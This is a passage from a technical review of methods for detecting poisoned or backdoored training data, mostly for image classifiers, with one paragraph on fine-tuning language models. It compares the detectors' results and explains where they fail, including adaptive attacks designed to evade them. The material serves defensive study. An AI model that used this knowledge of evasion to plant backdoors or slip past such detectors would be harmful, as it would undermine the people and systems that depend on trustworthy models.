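| 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | Kept |
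| 5 | 9 | 4 | 5 | Removed |
| 60 | 109 | 59 | 50 | Kept |

A group of five poisoned images passes when k = 3, because each image's nearest neighbours are others in the group, but not when k = 9. To catch a group, k generally has to be at least about twice the number of poisoned images. A group of 60 passes at any k, because there are too few planes to form a majority of the neighbours.

Setting k very high causes a different problem. Each clean plane has only 49 other planes to support it. At k = 100, the other 51 neighbours could all come from one nearby class, and the method would then drop the plane. Peri and colleagues recommend a k between one and two times the number of images per class. They found that the method worked less well when the target image's class had less than about 70% as many images as the other classes, but duplicating the images in the small class largely solved this.

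The Deep k-NN experiments used representations from networks trained on clean data. Against one attack, with 50 poisoned images at a time, Deep k-NN removed 799 of 800 poisoned images and 0.6% of the clean ones. A filter based on distance from the class centre removed 395 of the poisoned images. Against another attack, with five poisoned images in a set of about 500, Deep k-NN removed all 510 poisoned images across 102 trials and 4.3% of the clean ones. The distance filter removed 509 poisoned images, but also 9.1% of the clean ones.

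Larger amounts of poison defeat the method, as the example suggests. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* tested poison equal to 14% of a 500-image dataset, or about 70 images, which is more than the 50 clean images in the target's class. After filtering, Bullseye Polytope still succeeded 66% of the time, averaged over four networks and counting only attacks that had worked without a defence. Deep k-NN also did little against Gradient Matching, whose poison need not lie among images of another class. In Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman's 40-epoch tests, it reduced attack success only from 25% to 21%.

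Deep k-NN therefore suits defending against targeted attacks that use a few poisoned images on a pretrained network. It fails when enough of a poisoned image's neighbours share its label, either because the poisoned images form a large group or because they lie within the class they are labelled as, which could happen with a clean-label backdoor. For mislabelled backdoors, the result probably depends on the network. If it was trained on clean data, it should place a truck with a small trigger among other trucks, whose labels differ from its label "deer". A network trained on the poison may group all such trucks together, so that their labels match.

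Scoring each example without comparing it with others avoids the problem of groups. *GradSentry* (2026) does this when fine-tuning language models, using the spectrum of each example's own gradient. It flagged all the poison at every poison share tested, from 1% to 90% of the dataset. Two methods based on clustering did much worse when poison was very scarce or made up more than half the data. At shares of 5% or less, GradSentry's F1 score (which combines precision and the elimination rate) averaged 82%, which implies that very roughly 30% of the examples it flagged were clean.

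### Using examples that someone has checked

Defences that rely on verified clean images often need 100 or more of them. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when the checking is imperfect. One detector caught 99.95% of the poison when it learned from 100 clean images, but only 3% when one of the 100 was poisoned.

Such mistakes are likely with clean-label poison. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 professional inspectors from three data-labelling companies and gave each 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of them poisoned. The inspectors caught about nine in ten poisoned images with false labels, but missed over 86% of those with correct labels. They also flagged 9% of the clean images. Zeng and colleagues therefore select clean images automatically, by searching for a subset of the dataset such that a model trained on it does badly on the rest. In their tests, the selected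 images were all clean under a wide range of attacks.

Careful inspection may turn up poisoned images as well as clean ones, and SAGE, a method from Han and colleagues, uses both. By default, its verified set has only 22 images, two clean ones from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes plus two poisoned ones.

Fitting a classifier to 22 images would be hopeless, so SAGE learns no parameters from them. It first trains a network on CIFAR-100, a separate dataset, to place images of the same class close together. It then gives each image i in the untrusted dataset the score

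ĝ_i = Σ_j exp(τ s_ij) g_j / Σ_j exp(τ s_ij)

The sums run over the verified images j. The label g_j is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, and s_ij is the cosine similarity between the representations of images i and j (1 if they point in the same direction). τ sets how quickly an image's influence falls as it becomes less similar. The score is a weighted share of the verified images that are poisoned, and SAGE removes any image that scores at least 0.5.

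SAGE removes an image only if it is clearly more similar to the poisoned verified images than to the clean ones, because there are ten times as many clean ones. With τ = 13, the two similarities must differ by about 0.18, assuming the image has the same similarity to every clean image and a single, higher similarity to both poisoned ones.

Han and colleagues tested three targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, each with three sizes of pixel change, adding 500 poisoned images each time. SAGE caught at least 480 of them on average in every case, and attack success was at most 5%, compared with 15% to 100% without a defence. It removed 1.5% to 2.0% of the training set, and between a third and a half of the removed images were clean. Against Gradient Matching with a medium-sized pixel change, SAGE and EPIC both left attack success at 5%, but SAGE removed about 900 images and EPIC about 20,000.

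In the Gradient Matching tests, clean accuracy was 90% with SAGE and 95% without a defence. The loss of data probably explains little of this gap, since Deep k-NN removed fewer than 250 images and had about the same accuracy as SAGE.

SAGE was less effective elsewhere. On Tiny ImageNet it caught only half the poisoned examples, although attacks succeeded in two of 20 trials, down from six. Four clean-label backdoors that worked at least 90% of the time without SAGE still worked on 13% to 46% of inputs with the trigger.

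SAGE's results depend heavily on which verified images it is given. When the clean ones were drawn evenly from all classes, SAGE needed two poisoned ones to find most of the poison in the targeted attacks. When the clean ones were drawn at random, it needed about five poisoned ones and removed between 1,500 and 2,200 clean images, compared with about 200 when the classes were balanced.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, 1% of the images were poisoned, so an inspector who made no mistakes would have to check about 200 images on average to find even two poisoned ones. An inspector who missed 86% of the poisoned images would have to check about 1,400 and, at the error rate Zeng and colleagues measured, would also mark about 130 clean images as poisoned. SAGE therefore depends on an expert who is much better at spotting poisoned images than ordinary data labellers. Han and colleagues assumed that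 the verified labels were correct and did not test how errors would affect the method.

SAGE suits clean-label attacks whose poisoned images resemble one another, which is nearly the opposite of what EPIC requires. If the labels in the verified set are correct, the first assumption likely to fail is that the known poison resembles the rest. Han and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use more varied poison, perhaps weakening the attack, but leave testing this to future work.

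## Finding the class that contains the poisoned points

An outlier score ranks the images within a class, but every class has a highest-scoring image, even if none of its images are poisoned. The defender therefore has to decide which classes to filter before removing anything.

### What it costs not to know the target class

If 250 CIFAR-10 images are poisoned, removing 375 images from every class discards at least 3,500 clean images, or 7% of the clean data. Filtering only the target class leaves the nine classes without poison intact and discards at least 125 clean images.

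The same arithmetic explains the sacrifice rates that Qi and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. They let spectral signatures remove 1.5 times the true number of poisoned images from every class, and let SPECTRE remove the same number from only one class. The predictions in the table assume that the filter catches every poisoned image.

| Poisoned images | Method | Images removed | Clean images among them | Predicted sacrifice rate | Measured, standard attacks |
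|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 150 | Spectral signatures | 2,250 | 2,100 | 4.2% | 4.2–4.4% |
| 150 | SPECTRE | 225 | 75 | 0.15% | 0.2% |
| 300 | Spectral signatures | 4,500 | 4,200 | 8.5% | 8.5–8.9% |
| 300 | SPECTRE | 450 | 150 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

SPECTRE's much lower sacrifice rate therefore comes almost entirely from the number of classes it filters, and isn't evidence that it ranks images better. Filtering every class also removes more clean images as the number of classes grows. On GTSRB, a dataset of 43 kinds of traffic sign, spectral signatures should remove about 19% of the clean images when the poison is equal to 0.3% of the data, and Qi and colleagues measured about 18%.

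Filtering only one class takes less computation but is riskier, since a wrong choice removes only clean images and leaves all the poison. In *A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2022) tested an earlier spam defence that requires the user to specify which of the two classes is clean. Without that information, they applied it to each class in turn, starting with legitimate emails. When all the poison was in the other class (6,000 legitimate emails labelled as spam), the defence caught 11% of it and discarded 39% of the clean emails. A linear classifier trained on the remaining emails was right 57% of the time, compared with 75% with no defence.

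### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from the idea that a poisoned network puts a real deer and a truck with a trigger in the same class for different reasons, and that its activations should show the difference. The method has four steps.

1. Train a network on the untrusted data and record each image's activations in the last hidden layer.
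2. Within each class, reduce the activations to ten numbers with independent component analysis, a technique that looks for statistically independent directions.
3. Split the class into two clusters with k-means, which places two centres so that the points lie as close as possible to the nearer one.
4. Decide whether either cluster consists of poison.

The fourth step is the difficult one, because k-means returns two clusters for any class, clean or poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three tests.

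The simplest method uses cluster size. A clean class should split about evenly, while a poisoned class should split into poisoned and clean data, so a cluster is suspicious if its share of the class is smaller than the largest share an attacker could plausibly have poisoned.

Another test uses the silhouette score. A point's score is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the other cluster. An average score near 1 means the clusters are well separated, and an average near 0 means k-means has split a single group of points. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

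The relabelling test trains a new network without the suspicious cluster and uses it to classify the images in that cluster. If the network assigns l images their given label and p images the most common other label, the score is l/p. A score below 1 indicates poison, because a network that was not trained on the mislabelled trucks should classify them as trucks.

The table gives results for four of the ten classes tested, from handwritten digits (MNIST) and American traffic signs. Poison made up 30% of the warning-sign class and 15% of the other classes.

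| Class | Split, poisoned | Split, clean | Silhouette, poisoned | Silhouette, clean | Relabelling score, poisoned | Relabelling score, clean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Digit 2 | 15/85 | 43/57 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 8.4 |
| Digit 4 | 15/85 | 30/70 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0 | 15.5 |
| Speed limits | 15/85 | 37/63 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 3.5 |
| Warning signs | 29/71 | 45/55 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 5.8 |

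Relabelling was the only method that separated poisoned classes from clean ones in all ten cases. Size did not distinguish warning signs with 30% poison from a clean class of 4s, and silhouette score did not distinguish warning signs with poison from those without it.

Relabelling is slower because it requires training another network, and it works only if the poisoned points have false labels. In a clean-label attack, a poisoned picture of a deer is correctly labelled as a deer. A new network would probably also classify it as a deer, so relabelling would miss a cluster of such pictures.

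All three tests also need k-means to separate the poison. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that this does not work well for one-pixel triggers on CIFAR-10. Hayase and colleagues tested a clustering defence after specifying which of the two clusters it should remove images from. With 250 poisoned images and a one-pixel trigger, the attack still succeeded 90% of the time after retraining.

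### Comparing entropy scores across classes

To find the target class, SPECTRE extends the rule it uses to choose the number of dimensions. For each class, it finds the highest average entropy score after removing the suspicious images and rescaling by those that remain. It takes the class with the highest score to be the target.

Hayase and colleagues found that this rule picked the right class in every attack that succeeded more than 33% of the time. A wrong choice matters less in a weaker attack, though a trigger that works 25% of the time might still be enough for an attacker. The rule also always returns exactly one class, which is a larger limitation.

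### One group or two

*Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) addresses triggers that work only on images from one source class. The network then has to combine the trigger with the image's ordinary content, so poisoned and clean representations lie closer together than in a simple backdoor. The paper's defence, SCAn (Statistical Contamination Analyzer), learns from the other classes what normal variation looks like.

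SCAn assumes that each representation is the sum of two parts, r = μ_t + e. The identity μ_t is the same for every image in class t. The variation e, which includes lighting, pose and expression, follows the same distribution in every class. This is plausible for traffic signs and for faces, since anyone can smile or turn their head.

1. Estimate the covariance S of the variation from a small clean set containing all the classes.
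2. For each class, find the single centre μ_t that fits best.
3. Split the class into two groups at random, estimate both centres, reassign each image to the group that fits it better, and repeat until the groups stop changing.
4. Measure how much better two centres fit than one. With d² for squared distance after whitening with S, and μ_j for the centre of the group containing r, the measure is J = Σ [d²(r, μ_t) − d²(r, μ_j)], summed over the class.
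5. Compare J across classes. A class is suspicious if its J differs from the median by more than 7.39 times a robust estimate of the usual spread.

The last step is necessary because two centres fit any class better than one. If a clean class of 5,000 images follows a normal distribution, cutting it in half lowers the average squared distance by about 0.64, which makes J about 3,200. Adding 250 poisoned images whose centre lies 6 standard deviations away raises J to about 8,600. If they lie only 3 standard deviations away, separating them gives a J of about 2,100, less than the 3,200 from cutting the clean images in half, so the class would hardly stand out.

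Tang and colleagues trained 1,376 poisoned networks on GTSRB, covering every possible target class. For ordinary backdoors, SCAn and activation clustering both identified 95% of the target classes without flagging any clean ones. For triggers that work only on images from one source class, activation clustering had to flag 77.5% of the clean classes to identify 95% of the targets, while SCAn flagged 0.15%. On CIFAR-10, activation clustering flagged 21.1% of the clean classes and SCAn flagged none.

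The clean set can be small. In one test, 0.3% of the dataset was enough, and SCAn also tolerated contamination of up to about 17% of each class in this set.

These results do not hold on every dataset. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, Qi and colleagues ran two standard attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time. SCAn flagged nothing in either case, and activation clustering removed only clean images. SPECTRE removed all the poisoned images in both cases, so it must have chosen the right class.

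### Allowing clean classes to have several groups

Li and colleagues do not treat a second group as a sign of poison. They describe each class as a mixture of as many groups as the data justify, and then ask whether any group would fit better under another label. To decide how many groups are justified, they use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises complexity:

BIC = (number of parameters) × ½ log T − (log-likelihood of the data)

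Here T is the number of training points. A better fit raises the log-likelihood, so an extra group lowers the BIC only if the improvement in fit outweighs the penalty for its extra parameters. The defence has four steps.

1. Fit mixtures with different numbers of groups to each class and keep the one with the lowest BIC.
2. For every group in every class, calculate how the total BIC would change if the group were deleted and its points moved to the groups that fit them best, in any class. Do the same for keeping the group but moving out only the points that fit another class better.
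3. Make whichever single change lowers the BIC most, and repeat until no change lowers it.
4. Remove every training point that has ended up in a class other than the one on its label.

The penalty stops the method from splitting clean classes over small irregularities, but it also makes the method miss poison when there are few poisoned images. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, each group had 512 means and 512 variances, and there were 20,000 clean training images. An extra group therefore adds a penalty of about 5,070 units of log-likelihood. For 250 poisoned images to justify a separate group, the log-likelihood of each has to rise by about 20 units, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 6 standard deviations. With 50 images, the gap has to be about 14 standard deviations.

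This defence needs no clean set and can filter several classes at once. Li and colleagues designed it for poison that raises overall error, not for backdoors. They tested it on genuine examples with false labels, which fit another class better than the one they are labelled with. Clean-label poison in particular may not fit any other class better than its own.

### Clean classes with natural subgroups

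Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. They also poisoned the class of warning signs, which range from pedestrian crossings to merging lanes, with stop signs and speed limits. In both cases k-means separated poisoned from clean images almost perfectly, rather than splitting the clean images by type. They suggest this happened because the network had to learn to distinguish 7s from 4s, but not 7s from 8s, which shared a label. Tran and colleagues found a similar result when they merged cats and dogs.

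The size test can still fail on such a class. The merged class of 7s, 8s and 9s split 30/70 when it contained no poison. Qi and colleagues discarded any cluster smaller than 35% of its class, a rule that would have removed almost a third of this class's clean images.

Silhouette scores are unreliable too. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested them on triggers that work on networks that were never poisoned. Clean sets and sets that included images with triggers had overlapping scores, and many of the highest scores belonged to clean sets.

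Choosing between one group and two can be too narrow for text data. In Li and colleagues' unpoisoned email data, BIC was lowest with 21 groups of legitimate emails and 18 groups of spam, so finding a second group would have been little evidence of poison.

### Classes of unequal size

CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, but medical datasets may have over a thousand healthy cases for each cancer case. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) made nine of the ten MNIST classes smaller and labelled the poisoned images as the remaining large class. Activation clustering caught 62% of the poison when the large class was twice the size of the others, 32% when it was 100 times the size, and 0.1% when it was 200 times the size. The attacks also became more effective as the imbalance grew, even with the same number of poisoned images.

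Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to statistics calculated over whole classes, since large classes dominate these statistics and small classes make them noisy. SCAn's formula has a related weakness because J is a sum over images. In the example above, a clean class of 15,000 images would have a J of about 9,500, higher than that of the poisoned class of 5,250 images.

GTSRB is also unbalanced. Qi and colleagues found that SPECTRE removed none of the poison from it in three of four standard attacks. In the same three attacks, spectral signatures, which filtered every class, removed between 71% and 98% of the poison. Choosing the wrong class would explain SPECTRE's failure. Removing a fixed number of images takes a larger share of a small class, so the remaining images vary less and the removed ones look more extreme, even if the whole class is clean.

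Lin and colleagues' own defence scores each image individually, so it doesn't have to choose a class. It makes many copies of an image with random noise added, finds the largest change in any of the network's output probabilities for each copy, and averages these changes. A trigger usually still works through the noise, so the average should be lower for poisoned images than for clean ones. The defence uses a clean set to choose the threshold for flagging an image, with a proved limit on the probable rate of false alarms. SAGE, Han and colleagues' method, also scores images individually, by comparing them with verified examples.

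### Several target classes, or none

If an attacker poisoned more than one class, SPECTRE's rule would leave at least one of them unfiltered. Activation clustering checks each class separately, so the number of poisoned classes matters less. Chen and colleagues poisoned all ten MNIST classes, and clustering still identified almost every poisoned image.

SCAn lies between the two because it compares each class with the median. On GTSRB, with 1% of the data as a clean set, it began to miss target classes once there were eight or more. With a clean set of 18%, it could identify 21 target classes among the 43. Once more than half the classes contain poison, the median itself describes a poisoned class. Such an attack is easier to notice, though. On ImageNet, it lowered ordinary accuracy from 76% to 71%, and the triggers' success rate fell from 99% to 58%.

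The opposite case, in which nobody has poisoned the data, is probably more common. Qi and colleagues ran four defences on the clean CIFAR-10 training set. Activation clustering and SCAn removed nothing, but spectral signatures removed 15% of the images and SPECTRE removed 1.5%. These figures match an assumed maximum of 500 poisoned images, for which spectral signatures would remove 750 images from each of the ten classes and SPECTRE would remove 750 from only one. Neither method includes a check for whether every class is clean.

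Li and colleagues' method can reach that conclusion in principle, but it flagged 789 of roughly 17,500 clean emails. Most of these were ambiguous. A classifier trained on the other emails got only 59% of them right.

### An unknown class under a known label

All these tests search the training data for poison, but someone who downloads a trained network usually doesn't have that data. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2026) studies this case with poison that uses no trigger. The poisoned images come from a class the classifier was not designed to recognize, and they are all labeled as one of its known classes. The network learns to treat the unknown class as part of the known one, so an access control system might admit a category of people or objects that its developers never considered.

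The CIFAR-10 experiments covered every pairing of hidden and target class, which gave 90 poisoned networks. On average, these networks classified 93.4% of new images from the hidden class as the target class. Their accuracy on the nine known classes was 93.0%, compared with 93.5% for clean networks. On a ten-class subset of Tiny ImageNet, the attack succeeded 77.2% of the time. Ordinary testing would not reveal the problem, because the test set contains no images from the hidden class.

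This poison would also be hard to detect with some of the tests that use training data. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, half of the images with the target label came from the hidden class, so a size test would probably find an even split, which it treats as a sign of clean data. Relabelling could also fail, because the network has no correct label to assign. If trucks were the hidden class and their images were labelled "car", a network trained without them might still classify them as cars. Clustering might find the trucks, but as Yang, Miller and Kesidis point out, finding a cluster does not show whether it is a separate class or a legitimate subgroup.

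Their detector adapts class subspace orthogonalization, which Yang (2025) introduced for ordinary backdoors in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. Many detectors that inspect a trained network calculate a statistic for each class and look for one class with an extreme value. Each class's own features contribute to its statistic, and in the target class the trigger contributes too. Suppressing the classes' own features during the calculation sharply lowers the statistic for the clean classes, so the target class stands out.

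For a hidden class, the detector suppresses the features of all known classes together. It needs the network and 30 clean images per class, but no training data.

1. For each known class k, use the clean images to find which features the network needs to recognise that class, and average these features to get a direction μ_k.
2. Start with a random image z and adjust it to minimise C(z) + βH(z). C is the average similarity between the representation of z and the directions μ_k, counting negative similarities as zero. H is the entropy of the network's output probabilities, which is low when the network is confident, and β sets its weight.
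3. Repeat from 64 random starting points. Among the results that the network classifies confidently, keep the one with the lowest C.
4. If that C is below a threshold, report an attack and name the class to which the network assigns the image.

A clean network should not confidently classify an image that resembles none of its classes, but a network that has learned a hidden class may do so.

The AUROC was 0.89 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on the Tiny ImageNet subset. Two detectors designed for ordinary backdoors reached at most 0.60 on either dataset. A detection counted only if the detector identified the right class, so guessing would score far below the usual 0.5. The estimates of false alarms are rough because there were only ten clean networks per dataset.

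The detector identifies a class but not individual poisoned training images. A defender who also has the dataset could then search only that class. The optimised images may also help, once smoothing has removed fine-grained noise. On CIFAR-10, they often showed recognisable traces of the hidden class, such as cross-shaped outlines for aeroplanes and triangular sails for ships. A person could compare these traces with what the label is supposed to cover.

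## How accurately the detectors flag poisoned points

### Precision when poison is rare

A detector can catch nearly all the poison even when most of the images it flags are clean. With 150 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, or 0.3% of the training set, SPECTRE flags a fixed 225 images. If it catches all the poison, its precision is 150/225, or 67%, the highest possible with that many flags. The spectral signatures method flags 2,250 images because it filters every class. If 147 are poisoned, the elimination rate is 98% but the precision is only 6.5%.

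In general, if a share p of the dataset is poisoned, t is the elimination rate and f is the false positive rate, then

precision = t·p / (t·p + f·(1 − p))

A detector that catches 98% of poisoned images and wrongly flags 4.2% of clean ones has a precision of about 7% when 0.3% of the images are poisoned, 19% when 1% are, and 72% when 10% are. A detector tested on heavily poisoned data can therefore look far more precise than it would be against a realistic attack. When 0.3% of the images are poisoned, even a detector that catches all of them needs a false positive rate of about 0.3% or less for at least half of the images it flags to be poisoned.

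Deleting the 2,250 flagged images would remove 4.5% of the training set, which may be acceptable. But someone who wanted to inspect the flagged images, or find out who uploaded them, would have to go through about 15 images for each poisoned one.

### Four detectors and eight attacks

Qi and colleagues tested how far detectors depend on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean images of a class form separate groups in a network's representations. They trained a small network, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images per attack. They used six standard attacks from the literature and two adaptive attacks that they designed to weaken the separation. One adaptive attack used patches as triggers, and the other blended a faint picture into the image.

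The table shows the elimination rate of each detector, averaged over three runs.

| Attack | Silhouette score | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE | Attack success after SPECTRE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Patch | 0.47 | 98.0% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Trigger varies by image (Dynamic) | 0.44 | 87.8% | 30.6% | 62.9% | 99.8% | 7.7% |
| Clean-label | 0.40 | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% | 1.6% |
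| Trigger varies by image (ISSBA) | 0.39 | 63.5% | 0% | 91.8% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Works on one source class | 0.29 | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100% | 100% | 1.7% |
| Blended picture | 0.26 | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Adaptive, blended | 0.11 | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Adaptive, patch | 0.09 | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 94.8% |

The silhouette score is calculated as in activation clustering, but with the true poisoned and clean groups instead of groups found by an algorithm. It therefore measures how separate the poisoned and clean points are. A score of 0.47 means that a point is roughly half as far from its own group as from the other. At 0.09, the two distances are almost equal.

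SPECTRE caught at least 96% of the poison in every attack with a score of 0.26 or more, and almost none in attacks with a score of 0.11 or below. The detection rate of spectral signatures fell more gradually as the score decreased. On the adaptive patch attack, spectral signatures caught 15 poisoned images, while flagging 2,250 images at random would have caught about 7. On the adaptive blended attack, SPECTRE caught 6.9% of the poison, or about 10 images, while flagging 225 random images from the right class would have caught about 7.

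Averages over three runs can hide how much a detector's results vary between runs. Activation clustering's three rates of 31 to 33% could each come from one run that succeeded completely and two that failed completely. The results also slightly favour the defences, because Qi and colleagues trained networks with and without random flips and crops of the images and reported whichever gave the better defence.

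SPECTRE caught 94.7% of the poison when Qi and colleagues used the same patches in an ordinary attack, so the choice of trigger does not explain the failures. It caught none in either adaptive attack when they switched to two larger networks, to traffic signs or to a subset of ImageNet. Latent separability is therefore common but not necessary for a backdoor to work.

Qi and colleagues varied the number of poisoned images from 50 to 1,000 and found that the attacks became much easier to detect at the upper end, because the network then learns a strong signal for the trigger anyway. With too few poisoned images, the backdoor is weak: the adaptive blended attack succeeded 77% of the time with 150 poisoned images, 58% with 100 and only 18% with 50.

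Qi and colleagues used the true labels of which points were poisoned to fit the boundary that best divides poisoned from clean representations, and the two groups still had visibly different distributions on either side of it. A defender without those labels cannot fit this boundary, though verified examples of poison might help to approximate it.

Defences that do not rely on latent separability had mixed results. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the trained network and then make the network unlearn it, cut the success rate of the adaptive patch attack from 97.5% to 2.2%, but the adaptive blended attack still worked 72% of the time.

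### Confusion training

All four detectors look for a separation between clean and poisoned points after ordinary training, which an attacker can try to suppress. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* that defenders should use their control over training to create the separation themselves. Their method, confusion training, uses a network that does not have to be accurate, since the defender discards it after detection.

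1. Train a network on all the untrusted data, so that it learns any backdoor.
2. Continue training on two batches at a time. One comes from the untrusted data. The other comes from a small clean set, and the defender gives each of its images a new random wrong label at every step.
3. Drop the untrusted images with the highest loss and repeat step 2 on the rest, for several rounds.
4. Flag the images to which the network still assigns the label they came with.

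The loss in step 2 is

[loss on the untrusted batch + (λ − 1) × loss on the mislabelled clean batch] / λ

where λ is greater than 2, so the wrong labels count for more. They destroy the network's ability to connect the look of a deer with the label "deer". But the clean set contains no triggers, so the connection between the trigger and the target class survives. The wrong labels have to keep changing because a network could memorise fixed ones and fit the untrusted data as well, and then step 4 would flag everything. Step 3 raises the concentration of poison in each round. The method also tries to identify the target class first and searches only there.

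With 2,000 clean images, confusion training caught at least 94% of the poison in every attack on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and wrongly flagged at most 3.5% of the clean images. On the adaptive patch attack, it caught 96.0% of the poison and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the clean images. Only 150 images were poisoned in that attack, so about 9% of the flagged images were poison. A smaller clean set makes the network less confused. With 250 clean images, the method caught 84% of the poison in the same attack and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean images.

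On the full ImageNet training set, with 1.3 million images and 1% poison, confusion training caught at least 99.5% of the poison and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean images, a precision of about 91%. The paper's explanation is that a larger and harder dataset is more difficult to memorise. The low false positive rate may have a simpler explanation. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so each holds about 0.1% of the images. If the method searched only the target class, flagging every image in it would have given about the same false positive rate.

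Confusion training assumes that the network can still learn the backdoor once ordinary features no longer predict the labels. The elimination rate was 87% for an attack that weakens this assumption by making the target class depend on each image's true class. It was 84% when the trigger was a rotation of the image, which adds no unusual pattern. The method also often failed with two other network designs, VGG16 and DenseNet121. Qi and colleagues attribute these failures to the networks being harder to train.

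### ASSET

Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *ASSET* that confusion training is sensitive to its settings and to the amount of poison. They also argue that some clean-label triggers closely resemble the target class's own features, so disrupting those features also disrupts the backdoor. Their detector, ASSET (Active Separation via Offset), separates clean images from poisoned ones by training on two opposing goals.

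It alternates between lowering a loss on a trusted clean set and raising the same loss on the untrusted data. The clean images in the untrusted data resemble the trusted ones, so for them the two effects roughly cancel. For poisoned images only the increase applies, and they end up with a high loss. One suitable loss is the variance of the network's raw scores for the k classes:

L = (1/k) Σ (f_i − f̄)²

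Here f_i is the score for class i and f̄ is the average score. This loss is near zero when the network gives all classes nearly the same score. It uses no labels, so ASSET can also search unlabelled data for poison, such as the images developers use to pretrain a network before adapting it to a task. When Pan and colleagues adapted existing detectors to such data, each caught less than 26% of the poison on average.

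The basic version fails when poison is rare. If 0.3% of the data is poisoned and training uses batches of 128 images, about two-thirds of the batches contain no poison, and in those the step that raises the loss acts only on clean images. The basic version also fails when a network takes a long time to learn the backdoor, because by then the network can memorise which images belong to which set.

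ASSET therefore adds a second, much smaller network, which takes the outputs of a network trained on the poisoned data and is trained to output 0 for trusted images and 1 for untrusted ones. Clean images appear in both sets, so they get intermediate scores, while poisoned images appear only in the untrusted set and can score close to 1. The main network is then trained to raise the loss only on the images in each batch that score closest to 1.

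ASSET sets its final cut-off by fitting a normal distribution to the lower half of the images' losses, then flags any image whose loss would be extremely unlikely under that distribution. The defender must assume that at most half the data is poisoned, but does not have to estimate the amount.

Pan and colleagues also argue that a perfect detector exists in theory, because adding a trigger moves images outside the clean distribution. By a standard result in statistics, such a detector exists whenever two distributions do not overlap. The argument does not show how to find the detector, and it fails if the poisoned images could also occur naturally.

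### RPP and its guarantees

RPP (Randomized Probability Perturbation), Lin and colleagues' defence for unbalanced datasets, flags images whose class probabilities change unusually little when the defender adds noise. If p(x) is the list of class probabilities that a network trained on the untrusted data gives for image x, the score is

Δ(x) = (1/J) Σ_j max_k |p_k(x) − p_k(x + noise_j)|

Here J is the number of noisy copies. Three were enough in their experiments.

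With the default settings, the defender scores 100 clean images and flags any untrusted image that scores no higher than the sixth-lowest clean score. A clean untrusted image from the same source is equally likely to rank in any of the 101 positions among those scores, so the probability of a false alarm is 6/101, or 5.9%, regardless of how the scores are distributed.

This also lets the method adjust to unequal classes. As the largest class grows, the network's predictions become more stable for clean images too, so the threshold falls. It was around 0.5 for balanced data and about 0.001 when the largest class was 200 times the size of the others.

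A false positive rate of 5.9% is high when poison is rare. With 150 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, it produces about 2,900 false alarms and a precision below 5%. Flagging only images that score no higher than the lowest of the 100 clean scores would still produce nearly 500 false alarms, and a stricter threshold requires more clean images.

The false positive rate on balanced data was often above the 6% limit and reached 19.6% in one attack, but it stayed within the limit in a separate test on held-out clean images. This is probably because the network was trained on the untrusted images but not on the 100 clean ones. It may have memorised some of the untrusted images, which would make their predictions more stable and their scores lower, so the two sets would no longer be comparable.

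Lin and colleagues also state a certificate for poisoned images. Let σ be the size of the noise, ‖δ‖ the size of the trigger, p the network's probability for the target class when the trigger is present, and ζ an upper limit on the poisoned image's score, for which they use the detection threshold. Let q be an upper limit on how often the network chooses the target class for noisy copies without the trigger. The theorem promises detection if

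‖δ‖ ≥ σ(Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 1, p = 0.99, ζ = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the trigger would have to be at least 1.26 units in size.

However, the published proof shows the converse. It assumes a score no higher than ζ and derives that the trigger must be at least this large. This means RPP cannot flag poison with a smaller trigger, but it does not guarantee that RPP will flag poison with a larger one, so the evidence that RPP catches poison comes from experiments.

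### Thirteen detectors compared

Lin and colleagues tested RPP and 12 other detectors against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, making sure that each attack succeeded more than 90% of the time without a defence. The table shows some of the results, and each cell gives the percentage of poisoned images caught, followed by the percentage of clean images wrongly flagged. In the last column, the target class was 100 times the size of the others. Narcissus is a clean-label attack with a faint trigger.

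| Detector | Patch | Adaptive patch | Narcissus | Patch, unequal classes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spectral signatures | 93 / 6 | 86 / 7 | 12 / 9 | 30 / 5 |
| Activation clustering | 98 / 3 | 92 / 7 | 9 / 27 | 39 / 0 |
| Confusion training | 94 / 9 | 84 / 4 | 22 / 18 | 0 / 14 |
| ASSET | 90 / 18 | 56 / 21 | 92 / 4 | 0 / 0 |
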